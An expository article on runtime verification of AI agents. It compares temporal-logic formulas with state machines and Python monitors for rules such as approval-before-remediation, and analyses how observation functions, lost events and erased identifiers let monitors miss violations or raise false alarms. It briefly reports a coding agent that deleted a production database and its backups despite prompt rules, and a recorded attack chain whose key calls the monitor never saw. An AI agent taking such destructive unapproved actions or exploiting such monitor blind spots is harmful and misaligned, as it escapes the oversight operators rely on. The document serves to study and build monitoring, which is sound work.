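# Declarative and executable specifications for monitoring AI systems at runtime

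## Runtime monitoring and the two kinds of specification

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that studies how to check a system against a written requirement, either while the system runs or afterwards from a record of the run. A separate program, the monitor, reads what the system does step by step and reports whether the requirement still holds. The runtime verification research community grew out of a workshop in 2001, and its methods apply to any system with observable behaviour, including software, hardware, sensor networks and robots. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI systems, especially agents, which are language models that choose and call software tools over several steps.

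*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, the standard primer by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, divides runtime monitoring into three steps: specifying the behaviour, obtaining a monitor for it, and connecting the monitor to the system.

Writing a specification starts with choosing what to observe. An event is one recorded observation of the system, such as a tool call or a sensor reading, and a trace is the sequence of events from one run. A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable. Because that set is usually infinite, people can't list its members, so they describe it with a specification, which is a text in some language. One property can have many specifications, and a specification in English can leave it unclear which property its author meant.

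The monitor reads events and outputs a verdict at a point in the trace, usually satisfied, violated or undecided. A programmer can write the monitor by hand, or a tool can generate it from the specification, which is called monitor synthesis. Bartocci and colleagues give one reason to prefer synthesis, which is that standardised generated code gives more scope for proving the monitor correct. Engineers have to trust the monitor, even though they expect few guarantees from the system it checks.

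Instrumentation is the code that extracts events from the running system and passes them to the monitor. It also determines whether the system waits for the monitor's response after each event or keeps running while the monitor catches up.

### Why monitor an AI system rather than verify it beforehand

Model checking, an older method, examines every run that a model of a system allows, while runtime verification examines only the observed run. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that this makes the problem much easier. For nondeterministic finite automata, checking all runs is PSPACE-complete, while checking a single run is only NLOGSPACE-complete. Runtime verification also needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box.

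Verifying a neural network in advance means showing that no input in some range leads to a forbidden output. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, note that this problem is NP-complete in general and that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than any modern foundation model. For robots, they instead split off a small safety module, with two layers of 32 units each, and verified that. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that language models are also hard to verify because their behaviour is random, their reasoning is opaque and they are continually updated. A proof about one version would not automatically apply to the next.

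A monitor avoids all this by working from outward behaviour. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the monitor reads only a trace of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, not the model's internal reasoning.

A monitor gives information only about runs that happen, so *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats runtime verification as a complement to verification in advance, not a replacement for it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but noted that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This limit matters because the harm often lies in the sequence of actions. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a deletion that is dangerous because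 no one approved it, and the missing approval isn't visible in the deletion call itself.

### One requirement, written three ways

Take an incident-response agent of the kind that Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, uses as a test case. When a service fails, the agent collects diagnostics and applies a fix, or "remediation". It may apply a fix only after approval. (Ferrando's full version also requires a recent checkpoint and restricts what the agent may report to outsiders.)

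Microsoft's *Run modes* documents a setting that controls whether the Azure SRE Agent asks for approval before taking actions or acts on its own. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an incident at PocketOS, a software company that had no such approval step. A coding agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, despite the safety rules in its prompts.

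The events `diagnose`, `approved` and `remediate` are enough for the simplest form of the requirement. The instrumentation records `approved` once an authorised person's approval has passed validation, and `remediate` when the agent requests a fix, before the fix takes effect.

The first version is a state machine with three states. It starts in `waiting`.

```
waiting  -- approved  -->  cleared
waiting  -- remediate -->  violated
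every other event leaves the state unchanged
```

The second is a few lines of Python.

```python
approved = False
for event in trace:
    if event == "approved":
        approved = True
    elif event == "remediate" and not approved:
        print("violated")
        break
```

The third is a formula:

*always (remediate implies once approved)*

Its vocabulary comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses statements about order in a trace. Among the future-time operators, "next p" means that p holds at the following step, "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step, and "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step. "p until q" means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step until then. The past-time operators mirror these. "Previous p" means that p held one step ago, "once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier step,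 and "p since q" means that q held at some point and p has held at every step after it. "Implies" has its ordinary logical meaning, so the part in brackets is false only at a step where the agent requests a fix and no approval has yet occurred.

Now suppose the agent diagnoses the fault, requests a fix too early, receives approval, and requests the fix again.

| Step | Event | State machine | Python | once approved | remediate implies once approved | Whole formula |
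|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `diagnose` | waiting | no output | false | true | undecided |
| 2 | `remediate` | violated | prints "violated", stops | false | false | violated |
| 3 | `approved` | violated | – | true | true | violated |
| 4 | `remediate` | violated | – | true | true | violated |

All three detect the violation at step 2 because they describe the same property. If approval had come before the first request, the machine would have moved to `cleared` and stayed there. The verdict on the formula would have been "satisfied" from that step on, since no later event could break the rule.

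The English rule, "only after approval", doesn't specify whether one approval covers every later fix or only the next one. Under the formula, it covers every later fix, which may not be what the agent's operator wanted. If an engineer can withdraw an approval, a better formula is *always (remediate implies (not revoked since approved))*. A monitor for this formula can never return "satisfied" while the run continues, because an approval could always be withdrawn and a forbidden fix could follow. Leucker and Schallhart insist on the third verdict because it is misleading to call a requirement true merely because nothing has violated it yet, when the next event might.

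### What happens after a verdict

A monitor used for detection reports violations without intervening in the system. In enforcement, the monitor's verdict is used to block or change an action before it takes effect. Monitoring can happen online, while the system runs, or offline, using a stored trace after the run has ended. Enforcement requires online monitoring because offline verdicts come too late to prevent anything. It also requires the system to hold the action until the monitor returns a verdict.

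Suppose the monitor is used for enforcement and blocks the request at step 2. The fix never takes effect, but the request remains in the trace, so the "always" formula remains violated. If the policy is to block whenever the monitor reports a violation, the agent will also fail at step 4, even though it has a valid approval by then. Ferrando classes this as fail-stop behaviour and not as evidence that the later request is unsafe. It may be the right choice if the operator wants to abort the task after one bad request.

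Otherwise the operator needs a gate, which decides only whether the current request may go ahead given the history so far. A gate refuses step 2 and permits step 4. The formula becomes a gate if we drop "always" and evaluate the rest again at each step, and the second-last column of the table shows the results. The Python code becomes a gate if we delete `break`. In the state machine, an early `remediate` must produce a refusal and leave the machine in `waiting`. Ferrando's temporal monitor works as a gate of this kind. A second monitor or a log can still record the bad attempt.

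### Executable and declarative specifications

The state machine and the Python program are executable specifications because each can run directly as the check. The formula is declarative, meaning it describes which traces are acceptable but contains no procedure for checking them.

Bartocci and colleagues distinguish executable specifications, such as state machines, which can be run directly, from declarative ones, such as temporal logic formulas, for which it is more common to generate a monitor from the specification. They add that executable specifications tend to have more straightforward monitoring algorithms, but also tend to be lower-level and less able to capture a property at a high level of abstraction.

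Peled and Havelund (2024), in *Operational and Declarative Runtime Verification and their Combination*, call executable specifications "operational" and describe them as relating each new event to the previous one. They say these specifications suit calculations that accumulate over a run, and that a very simple algorithm can execute them. For instance, one line of Python can keep a running total of what an agent has spent. Declarative specifications give a "big picture" of the desired sequence but become hard to monitor efficiently once they involve arithmetic and other data operations.

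A growing requirement shows what "lower-level" means in practice. Suppose a fix needs a checkpoint as well as an approval, in either order. The formula becomes *always (remediate implies (once approved and once checkpoint))*. The state machine now needs five states, one for each combination of preconditions already met (neither, approval only, checkpoint only, both) and one for violation. With *n* preconditions it needs 2ⁿ + 1 states, so ten preconditions take 1,025. The Python program avoids this growth because it needs only one more variable per precondition, but a reader has to work out the rule from the assignments and tests. Bartocci and colleagues make a similar point with a traffic light. If one formula describes its normal behaviour and another its behaviour in an emergency, a logical connective can combine them, whereas two automata have to run side by side or merge into one that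 is hard to read. How heavily this should count against executable specifications has long been disputed.

The line between the two kinds is blurred. In *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, Falcone, Krstić and colleagues classified 60 tools and found several ways to get from a formula to a verdict. DejaVu translates the formula into a Scala program and runs it, which closely matches the primer's picture. Eagle builds an object in memory from the formula and rewrites it as events arrive. MonPoly interprets the formula as a query over the recorded events, much as a database would, without generating a separate monitor. Its users can therefore run a temporal formula as written, just as they could an executable specification.

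A more robust test is who supplies the checking procedure. Whoever wrote the Python version wrote the loop, the variable and the order of the tests, but the formula includes none of these because MonPoly uses one general algorithm to check every formula it accepts. Falcone and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they specify correct use of a file both as an automaton and as a temporal formula. They call the automaton operational because it describes the operations that process the input, and the formula declarative because it states "what should happen (and not how to check this)". Regular expressions also count as declarative, although most programmers think of them as something to run.

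### Two separate abstractions

"Abstraction" can mean two different things in this field, and either can go wrong while the other is in order.

An observation function maps what the system does to the events a monitor receives. Part of it, the labelling function, determines which named facts hold at a step, for example whether a message from an engineer grants approval. Kekatos and colleagues describe a case from STAC, a collection of recorded attack chains against agents. The agent made four tool calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation of the deletion and the deletion itself. The observation function dropped the first two and passed on an approval event followed by a destructive-action event, so the monitor for their approval rule reported no violation.

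Every specification, whatever its style, depends on this mapping. If the labelling function accepts the agent's own claim that a fix is approved, the state machine, the Python code and the formula will all allow the fix. Ferrando excludes such claims as evidence and relies on application code outside the model to validate approvals.

The other abstraction replaces a checking procedure, such as a loop with a variable in it, with a statement of what is required, such as "once approved". The monitor still observes the same events.

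An agent may handle two incidents at once, and an approval for incident A should not license a fix for incident B. If the events carry no incident identifier, the difference is lost in the first abstraction, and a better specification language cannot recover it. If they carry one, both styles can express the rule. The Python keeps a set of approved incidents instead of a single true-or-false variable. The formula becomes *for every incident i, always (remediate(i) implies once approved(i))*. This formula belongs to metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which extends LTL with time limits and variables that range over data such as incidents, files or payees.

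## The argument over whether specifications should be executable

The dispute over executable specifications predates runtime verification and began with ordinary programs. During the 1980s, some software engineers proposed specifications that a computer could run, so that users could try out a program's behaviour before it was built. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a machine can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied in the same journal with executable versions of their examples.

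"Executable" has a stronger meaning in this argument than it does for a monitor. A specification of a sorting program describes how the output list relates to the input list, and executing that specification means finding the output.

### The case against executability

Hayes and Jones want a specification to state the properties of a correct result and leave out the algorithm. In one of their examples, D is the greatest common divisor of I and J if D divides both and no larger number does. The definition is complete, but it gives no method for finding D.

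Euclid's algorithm is a method for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until the remainder is 0. For 18 and 12, the remainders are 6 and 0, so the answer is the last divisor, 6. A reader who has only these steps needs a short proof to see that they produce the greatest common divisor.

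An executable specification can also fix details that the requirement leaves open. Suppose a program must sort the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) by their number. (1, a) has to come first, but the other two may follow in either order. Insertion sort keeps records with equal numbers in their original order, while quicksort may not. If the specification is an insertion sort, a programmer may think the original order is required and rule out quicksort unnecessarily.

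Hayes and Jones also doubt that running a specification gives much assurance, because each run tests only one case, while a proof can cover them all. And they want to be able to specify problems that no program can solve, such as the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops).

They concede that it is hard to relate a specification to what users need and that test runs allow some early validation, but they think people should look for solutions other than executable languages.

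### Fuchs's reply

Fuchs wrote his versions in a logic language similar to Prolog, in which the programmer states conditions and the language searches for values that meet them. His specification of the greatest common divisor keeps the original's conditions that D divides both numbers and that no larger E does. To make it run, he added a generator that proposes candidates for D and E, an approach he calls generate-and-test. For 12 and 18, it tries the numbers from 1 to 12, finds that 1, 2, 3 and 6 divide both, and keeps 6. This shows that a specification can be both declarative and executable.

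The generator needs an upper limit because the natural numbers never end, and the search for a larger common divisor would otherwise never finish. Here the limit is easy to find, since no positive number has a divisor larger than itself. Hayes and Jones doubted that limits for other problems would be as easy to find. Fuchs grants that they may not be and suggests making an educated guess, though a guess that is too low can make the search miss the answer. Newer tools have the same difficulty. *ExSpec* (Ratschan, 2023) describes a solver that executes logical specifications over the integers by enumerating possibilities, and the solver's efficiency depends on bounds that the user provides for every variable.

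Two of Fuchs's examples counter the objection that executing a specification forces a choice among acceptable results. His sorting specification returns both acceptable orders for the three records above. His other example is a differential file, which lists the deletions and additions that turn an old file into a new one. Suppose the old file has two identical lines and the new file has one. Hayes and Jones point out that either line could have been the one deleted. Fuchs ran his specification of file updates in reverse, supplying both files and leaving the edits unknown, and got the two expected answers. He notes that the specification also permits three more, which delete both lines and then add one back in different places. Running the specification also showed that it allows roundabout edits that perhaps nobody had in mind.

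Discoveries like this are the main reason Fuchs wants specifications to be executable. He considers incorrect software a worse problem than limited expressive power. No formal method can check a specification against requirements that nobody has formalised, so he wants people to be able to execute specifications as well as inspect them and reason about them.

An example in Fuchs's paper unintentionally shows how printed output can make a mismatch with a definition easy to see. Hamming numbers are the natural numbers whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Hayes and Jones define them by the condition that if a prime divides the number, then that prime is 2, 3 or 5. The number 1 meets this condition vacuously, because no prime divides it, but Fuchs's list of Hamming numbers up to 20 starts at 2. Either his translation changed the definition or the definition admits a number he didn't want.

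*Verus-SpecGym* applies the same kind of validation to specifications written by AI. It is an environment for testing how well AI agents turn problem statements into formal specifications. A tool converts the agent's specification into executable checks and runs them on test cases. In one example, the checks reject a correct output for the input "(())", and the agent revises its specification before submitting it.

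Fuchs made several concessions of his own:

- The added generators make his specifications slightly less abstract than the originals.
- Generate-and-test can be very slow. His sorting specification tries permutations of the input until one is in order, and ten records have 3,628,800 permutations. He suggests testing each permutation while it is still incomplete, which abandons bad ones early.
- Finitely many tests cannot establish how a program behaves in general.
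- Executability contributes little to deriving the final program or to verifying it against the specification.

The papers by Fuchs and by Hayes and Jones are less opposed than their titles suggest. Fuchs showed that a set of supposedly awkward specifications can run, but not that every useful specification can. His program for the infinite sequence of Hamming numbers terminates only if someone asks for a finite part of the sequence. *Agile Specifications* (2009) attributes to Hayes and Jones the view that executing declarative specifications is infeasible, and suggests that two decades of advances may have changed this. But in their abstract, Hayes and Jones object to languages that exclude whatever cannot run, a problem that faster solvers don't resolve.

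### What changes when the specification is a monitor

A monitor only checks a result that the system has already produced. To check a sorted list of ten records, a program makes nine comparisons and confirms that the records are the same ones as before, without searching through the permutations. Checking therefore avoids most of the inefficiency that Fuchs conceded, which removes much of the case against running a declarative specification.

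An executable specification can still be inefficient to run. *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, by Roşu and Havelund, defines LTL on finite traces in a way that a computer can execute immediately, but reports that this is quite inefficient as a monitoring procedure. Better algorithms exist, and they are part of the question of how a tool turns a formula into a running monitor.

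The objection about forced choices is also weaker when a state machine serves as a check. The machine doesn't output a behaviour, so it can accept an approval and a checkpoint in either order. Its author has to spell out both orders, which takes effort but doesn't rule anything out.

The warning about restricted languages applies better to monitoring, especially when formulas contain variables. Suppose an operator wants a list of every payee that an agent has never paid. The trace contains the payees it has paid, but the others could have any name, so no monitor can list them. Bartocci and colleagues mention one remedy, letting variables range only over the "active domain", the values that occur in the events. The formula can then run, but it no longer covers payees absent from the trace, which is the trade-off Hayes and Jones warned about.

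The worry that readers will mistake an algorithm for the requirement came up again at a seminar on specification languages at Schloss Dagstuhl in November 2017. *A Shared Challenge in Behavioural Specification*, by Havelund, Leucker and colleagues, reports the discussions. One working group argued that a specification should be much simpler than the implementation, because otherwise both come from the same way of thinking and end up with the same bugs.

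Suppose an approval should cover only one fix. A programmer who forgets to reset the `approved` variable in the agent's code may well forget it in a Python monitor too. Writing the requirement as a formula makes this mistake less likely only if the author thinks about the requirement afresh. The formula *always (remediate implies once approved)* has the same gap, because it allows any number of fixes after a single approval.

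### Composition and underspecification

The strongest argument for declarative languages in monitoring is that they make requirements easy to combine. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider et al., 2018) explains that this matters for distributed systems because each participant imposes its own requirements. The full specification therefore consists of smaller ones from different users and may change while the system runs. An AI agent can be in a similar position if its operator, a security team and a customer all set rules for it.

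In a logic, "and" means that a trace must belong to both sets of acceptable traces. A person can combine two rules by writing that one word between them, without knowing how a monitor will check either rule. The standard way to combine two state machines is to build a new machine with one state for each pair of original states, so that each event updates both states in the pair. Combining two ten-state machines can therefore require up to 100 states. Running the two machines side by side avoids building the larger one, but then something outside them has to combine their verdicts.

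Negating a specification written in a logic also takes one word. Negating a deterministic state machine, which has exactly one next state for each event, is nearly as easy, because it only requires swapping the accepting and rejecting states. If the machine may have several possible next states, negating it first requires converting it into a deterministic one, which can increase the number of states exponentially.

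Not every declarative language has these advantages, though. Regular expressions in their basic form have no operator for "and" or "not". Bartocci and colleagues try to express that a traffic light never shows yellow immediately after red:

*((green | yellow)\* red+ green)\**

Here the bar means "or", the star means any number of repetitions and the plus means one or more. They point out that the expression doesn't match the trace green, yellow, red, although that trace obeys the rule. Every repetition has to end with a green after a red, so the expression rejects runs that stop before that green. They propose describing the forbidden pattern, "red yellow", and treating a match as a violation. In temporal logic the rule is *always (yellow implies not previous red)*, with no need to reverse the meaning of a match.

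Underspecification means leaving open whatever the requirement leaves open, which a formula does by not mentioning it. The approval formula places no condition on `diagnose`, so the agent may run diagnostics at any time. A state machine needs a convention for events that have no matching arrow. Havelund and Reger (2017), in *Runtime Verification Logics*, distinguish "next" semantics, which they consider more typical of state machines, from the "skip" semantics usual in state charts. Such an event counts as a failure under next semantics but leaves the machine in its current state under skip semantics. The approval machine in the previous section needed the line "every other event leaves the state unchanged" because without it, a tool with next semantics would report a violation as soon as the agent ran `diagnose`.

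### A formula that went wrong

In their traffic-light example, Bartocci and colleagues join a formula φ1 for normal behaviour to a formula φ2 for emergencies. They give the total behaviour as

*φ1 or (emergency implies φ2)*

This formula is wrong. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so when there is no emergency, the part in brackets is true, and the "or" makes the whole formula true whatever the lights do. When there is an emergency, the formula is true for either kind of behaviour, including a light that carries on as normal.

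The total behaviour should be

*((not E) implies φ1) and (E implies φ2)*

where E stands for "eventually emergency". The table compares the two, reading "emergency" in the primer's formula as E as well.

| Emergency occurs | φ1 holds | φ2 holds | Primer's formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | either | true | true |
| no | no | either | **true** | false |
| yes | yes | yes | true | true |
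| yes | yes | no | **true** | false |
| yes | no | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | no | false | false |

Under the strict rules of LTL, the primer's version is even weaker, because a bare "emergency" refers only to the first step of the trace. If the first event is `green`, the formula is true whatever happens later, so a monitor would immediately return "satisfied" as its final verdict.

For an AI agent, the same mistake could be serious. Suppose φ1 requires approval before every fix and φ2 sets looser rules for a declared emergency. A monitor for the primer's formula would let an agent apply any fix without approval, as long as it never declared an emergency.

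The corrected formula has the right truth values for complete runs, but it is still awkward to monitor. Take φ1 to be the rule against yellow after red, and φ2 to be the rule that no green may follow an emergency. After the events `green`, `red`, `yellow`, the light has broken the normal rule. The verdict is still "undecided", because an emergency might yet occur and φ1 would then no longer apply. An engineer who wants an immediate verdict should let the past decide which rule applies at each step:

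*always ((not once emergency) implies (yellow implies not previous red)) and always (once emergency implies not green)*

This formula is violated at the third event. As a state machine that starts in `normal`, the same property looks like this:

```
normal     -- red            -->  after_red
normal     -- emergency      -->  emergency
after_red  -- red            -->  after_red
after_red  -- yellow         -->  violated
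after_red  -- emergency      -->  emergency
after_red  -- anything else  -->  normal
emergency  -- green          -->  violated
every other event leaves the state unchanged
```

The machine is longer than the formula, but if it failed to constrain normal behaviour, the arrow from `after_red` to `violated` would be missing, and a reader would probably notice that in a machine this small. The error in the primer's formula is harder to spot because every part is present and only the connectives are wrong.

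The primer makes another slip of this kind when it defines "always φ" as "φ until false". Under the usual meaning of "until", the second part must eventually become true, and "false" never does, so no trace could satisfy "always". The definition works only with "weak until", which the primer introduces a few lines later and in which the second part doesn't have to become true.

Specialists made these errors in an introduction to their own field, so inexperience is a poor explanation. Two errors are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but the Dagstuhl participants suggest why they happen. People often understand "or" as "one or the other but not both" and associate "implies" with causation. Under those everyday readings, the emergency formula sounds roughly right.

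Fuchs's argument applies well here, because anyone who runs the primer's formula on `green`, `red`, `yellow` will see "satisfied" where they expected a violation. The Dagstuhl group likewise wants specification tools to include simulation and vacuity checks, which look for formulas that are true only because nothing triggers their conditions.

### What language designers make of the dispute

The trouble that declarative languages have with arithmetic begins with simple counting. Suppose an agent may apply at most two fixes in a run. In LTL, an engineer has to rule out a third:

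*not eventually (remediate and next eventually (remediate and next eventually remediate))*

A limit of 100 would need 101 copies of `remediate`, while in Python the limit is one number that is trivial to change. The Dagstuhl group made this complaint about both temporal logics and plain state machines, and noted that people either write needlessly complex specifications or extend the language with counters. They recommended combining declarative and imperative styles. They were also willing to use programming languages for monitors, provided that the monitors use a limited set of features and avoid side effects (changes to the system being monitored).

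Havelund and Reger treat the question as one of language design. They argue that monitoring languages differ from the temporal logics of model checking partly because events carry data. A monitor often has to relate values from different moments, as in the rule that matches approvals to incidents, and this requires more expressive languages and makes monitoring more complex. They describe the many existing languages as a design space, with languages that differ in features, expressiveness and usability. Meredith, Jin and colleagues (2011) similarly doubt that any one logic suits all purposes, and built their monitoring framework to accept different formalisms.

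Whether engineers find formulas or state machines easier to read is harder to settle by argument. A second Dagstuhl group thought declarative specifications tended to be more concise and therefore potentially more readable, but called this very subjective and noted that diagrams make automata much easier to understand. The evidence was anecdotal, and the group couldn't tell whether the advantages seen in small specifications would extend to realistic ones. A participant in another group recalled showing people from industry temporal logic and, at a later meeting, equations over streams of events. One of them asked why they hadn't seen the equations first. To find out which style leads to fewer mistakes, researchers would have to give people the same requirements in both and count the errors.

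## What an abstract view of an AI system keeps and loses

Whether a specification is declarative or executable, someone has to decide which of an AI agent's actions become events and what each event records. Bartocci and colleagues treat this choice as part of writing the specification, because it limits which properties the specification can describe.

### One requirement at three levels

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer database, files and email, and sets the rule "customer data must not leave the company". A monitor can't check this rule as written.

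One level down, the rule refers to classes of events. Let `read_customer` stand for any action that gives the agent customer data, and `send_outside` for any action that passes information to someone outside the company. One possible formula is

*always (send_outside implies not once read_customer)*

Once the agent has read customer data, it may send nothing outside for the rest of the run.

At the lowest level, the events are named tool calls with arguments. Here is a short run at this level, with the event class that each call belongs to:

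| Step | Tool call | Event class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `query_db(table="customers", filter="overdue")` | `read_customer` |
| 2 | `write_file(path="overdue.csv")` | none |
| 3 | `send_email(to="ana@ourfirm.example", attach="overdue.csv")` | none |
| 4 | `upload(url="https://partner.example/in", file="overdue.csv")` | `send_outside` |

A monitor for the formula reports a violation at step 4. But the agent may not have broken the company's rule, because the partner might be a debt collector working under contract.

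Getting from the business rule to the event classes takes policy decisions. Someone has to say whether a contractor counts as outside, and whether monthly totals are customer data or only records about named people. Someone also has to decide whether the agent must stop sending anything at all or only the data it has read. The formula above takes the strict line, so an agent that has looked up one customer can't order printer paper. A more permissive formula follows individual items of data:

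*for every item d, always (send_outside(d) implies not once customer_data(d))*

This version also requires the level below to determine at step 2 that `overdue.csv` contains rows from the customer table and to record the event `customer_data("overdue.csv")`.

Mapping event classes to tool calls takes technical knowledge, such as which tables hold customer data, which domains belong to the company and which tools can send data. If the agent can run shell commands, it can upload a file with `curl`, and a mapping that covers only `send_email` and `upload` will miss it. The mapping also goes out of date whenever someone gives the agent a new tool. Checking a tool call against a list of arguments can't establish whether an email paraphrases a customer record, so the labelling function may have to be a language model, which also makes mistakes.

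### The observation function

Ferrando defines the mapping from system to monitor in two stages. Projection, written π, selects the parts of an event that a particular monitor may receive. Abstraction, written α, translates those parts into the monitor's input. Either stage can discard the event, which Ferrando writes as ε. The observation function for a single event is then

obs(e) = α(π(e))

and for a trace it is

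obs(e₁ … eₙ) = obs(e₁) … obs(eₙ), with every ε removed.

In the customer-data example, projection might keep the tool's name and the recipient's address but drop the text of the email. Abstraction then turns an email to an outside address into `send_outside` and discards an email to a colleague, so step 3 never reaches the monitor.

Other definitions keep a place for events the observer can't see. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, treats each event as a set of facts, some of which the observer can see. A step with no visible facts still appears as an empty step. In one example, *p* holds at every step of a healthy system's run, while a faulty system's run has one step where an invisible error occurs instead of *p*. An observer who receives the empty step can infer the error. If the observation function deleted empty steps, both runs would look like an unbroken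 series of *p*, and the observer couldn't detect the error.

### When the view is good enough

Let H be the set of histories that can occur in a deployment, and let b(τ) be the correct answer after history τ, for example "permit" or "refuse". Ferrando calls an observation function sufficient for b on H if

for all τ and τ′ in H: obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

In words, if two histories look the same to the monitor, the requirement must give them the same answer.

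An exact monitor is a function b̂ that computes the correct answer from the observations alone, so b(τ) = b̂(obs(τ)) for every τ in H. Ferrando proves that such a function exists if and only if the observation function is sufficient.

*Proof.* Suppose b̂ exists, and take two histories that look the same. Since b̂ receives the same input for both, it returns the same answer for both, and that answer is correct for both. So the requirement gives them the same answer. Now suppose instead that the condition holds. For each observed sequence w, pick any history τ in H with obs(τ) = w, and define b̂(w) as b(τ). It doesn't matter which history we pick, because the condition guarantees that all of them have the same answer. ∎

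The proof shows why no specification language or algorithm can make up for a missing incident identifier. It doesn't give an efficient way to compute b̂ or a limit on how much of the trace must be stored to compute it.

Whether a view is sufficient depends on the deployment. If an agent handles only one incident per run, H contains no histories that mix incidents, so the monitor doesn't need incident identifiers. If trusted code has already validated an approval, the monitor needs the result but not the credential. Sufficiency also depends on which verdicts the monitor must distinguish, since a view may be enough to detect violations but not to tell "satisfied" from "undecided".

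An abstract view can also reveal an error only after a delay. In another of Bollig's examples, an invisible error occurs while the system is showing *p*. The system shows *p* once more and then *r* forever, which a healthy run never does. At the moment of the error, the healthy and faulty histories look the same, so the view isn't sufficient to determine whether an error has occurred yet. Two steps later, the observer sees *r* and can tell that one has. That may be soon enough for a monitor that only reports problems, but a gate has to allow or block an action before it takes effect.

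### A test with information removed

Ferrando tested the condition on a workflow that crosses two pieces of software. An agent built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, obtains approvals through a local tool. It sends incident reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI applications and external tools. The requirement is that a report on an incident needs an earlier approval for that same incident:

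*report(s) implies once approved(s)*

Reelay, a temporal-logic monitoring tool, checked this rule separately for each incident. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, checked each report's destination and text.

The seven constructed test runs covered a matching approval, a missing approval, an approval for the wrong incident, and an approval that was only claimed in the report's arguments. They also covered a forbidden destination, a secret in the text, and a harmless report after a refused one. The runs contained eight reporting requests, six unsafe and two safe. Ferrando ran all seven under three different views and used the server's record to confirm which reports had gone out.

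| Events available to the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP, with incident identity | 0 | 0 |
| LangGraph and MCP, identity erased | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only, with incident identity | 0 | 2 |

Without incident identities, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looks the same as an approval and a report that both concern A. The monitor should block the first sequence and allow the second, so this view is insufficient, and the report on B was sent. Detecting the other five unsafe requests didn't require telling incidents apart, because each either had no approval or failed the check on destination and text.

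With only MCP events, the monitor received the reporting requests but none of the approvals. It could not distinguish approved reports from unapproved ones, so it blocked both safe requests.

A single pair of histories that look alike in an abstract view but need different answers proves the view insufficient. Eight hand-made requests are enough to provide such a pair, though they don't measure how often agents run into these cases.

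### False alarms and misses

The two reduced views fail the same condition but lead to opposite errors. One monitor accepted an approval for the wrong incident, while the other treated approvals it couldn't observe as never given.

The direction of the error depends on a label's role in the rule. Some labels can only contribute to a violation, while others can only exempt an action from the rule.

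| Label | Applied too widely | Applied too narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| `send_outside` (can cause a violation) | False alarm: the mapping treats a company-owned domain as external | Miss: the mapping overlooks `curl` |
| `approved` (can excuse an action) | Miss: the mapping accepts the agent's own claim | False alarm: the mapping overlooks approvals given by phone |

The same label can also satisfy one requirement and create another. If every fix needs a checkpoint and every checkpoint needs an approval, a spurious `checkpoint` event may hide the fact that a fix had no checkpoint and also trigger a false alarm about a missing approval.

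An engineer who knows what the view leaves out can choose which error to accept. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) does this for state machines whose monitors miss some events. Its example is a rule for programs that step through a collection. After creating an iterator (*c*), the program may fetch the next item (*n*) repeatedly, but not after updating the collection (*u*).

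Suppose the monitor receives *c*, then a note that it has missed two events, then *u* and *n*. The program has broken the rule, whatever the missing events were. If the last two events are *u* and *u* instead, whether the program has broken the rule depends on the missing events. They could have been *n n*, which is allowed, or *u n*, which is a violation.

Kushwaha and colleagues' monitor therefore tracks every state the original machine might be in. If it reports a violation only when the error state is the sole possibility, it never raises a false alarm but misses some violations. They prove that no other monitor without false alarms can catch more violations from the same incomplete record. The monitor can instead report a violation as soon as the error state is possible, which catches every violation but raises some false alarms.

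They also simulated the version without false alarms on 26 properties, using random traces of 5 to 10 events. At repeated points in each trace, monitoring could switch off for a few events. When the chance of this was 10%, the monitor caught between 56% and 95% of violations, depending on the property. At 30%, it caught between 15% and 82%. Random traces don't represent real programs well, but the wide range suggests that the same loss of events can barely affect detection for some properties and severely reduce it for others.

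Neither policy helps much when identities are erased, as in Ferrando's example. Any report that follows an approval might concern a different incident from the one approved, so a gate that blocks every uncertain request would block every report, including the two safe ones. A gate that blocks only definite violations would again let through the report on incident B.

#### Missing facts and false facts

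Ordinary LTL monitors treat any fact absent from an event as false, so they can report violations that didn't happen. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated rover that inspects barrels at a nuclear site. One rule forbids the rover to abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. The rover detects gamma radiation and rightly turns back, but the reading never reaches the monitor, which reports a violation.

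The same incomplete trace also makes the monitor wrongly return "satisfied" for the requirement that at some point the rover finds a barrel without a cut and moves on to the next one. The first barrel has a cut, but the trace omits it.

Ferrando and Malvone's monitor explicitly records a fact as true or false, or records neither if it can't determine which. If it can't distinguish cuts from rust stains, for example, the two share one label, which is true only when both are present and false only when both are absent. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict.

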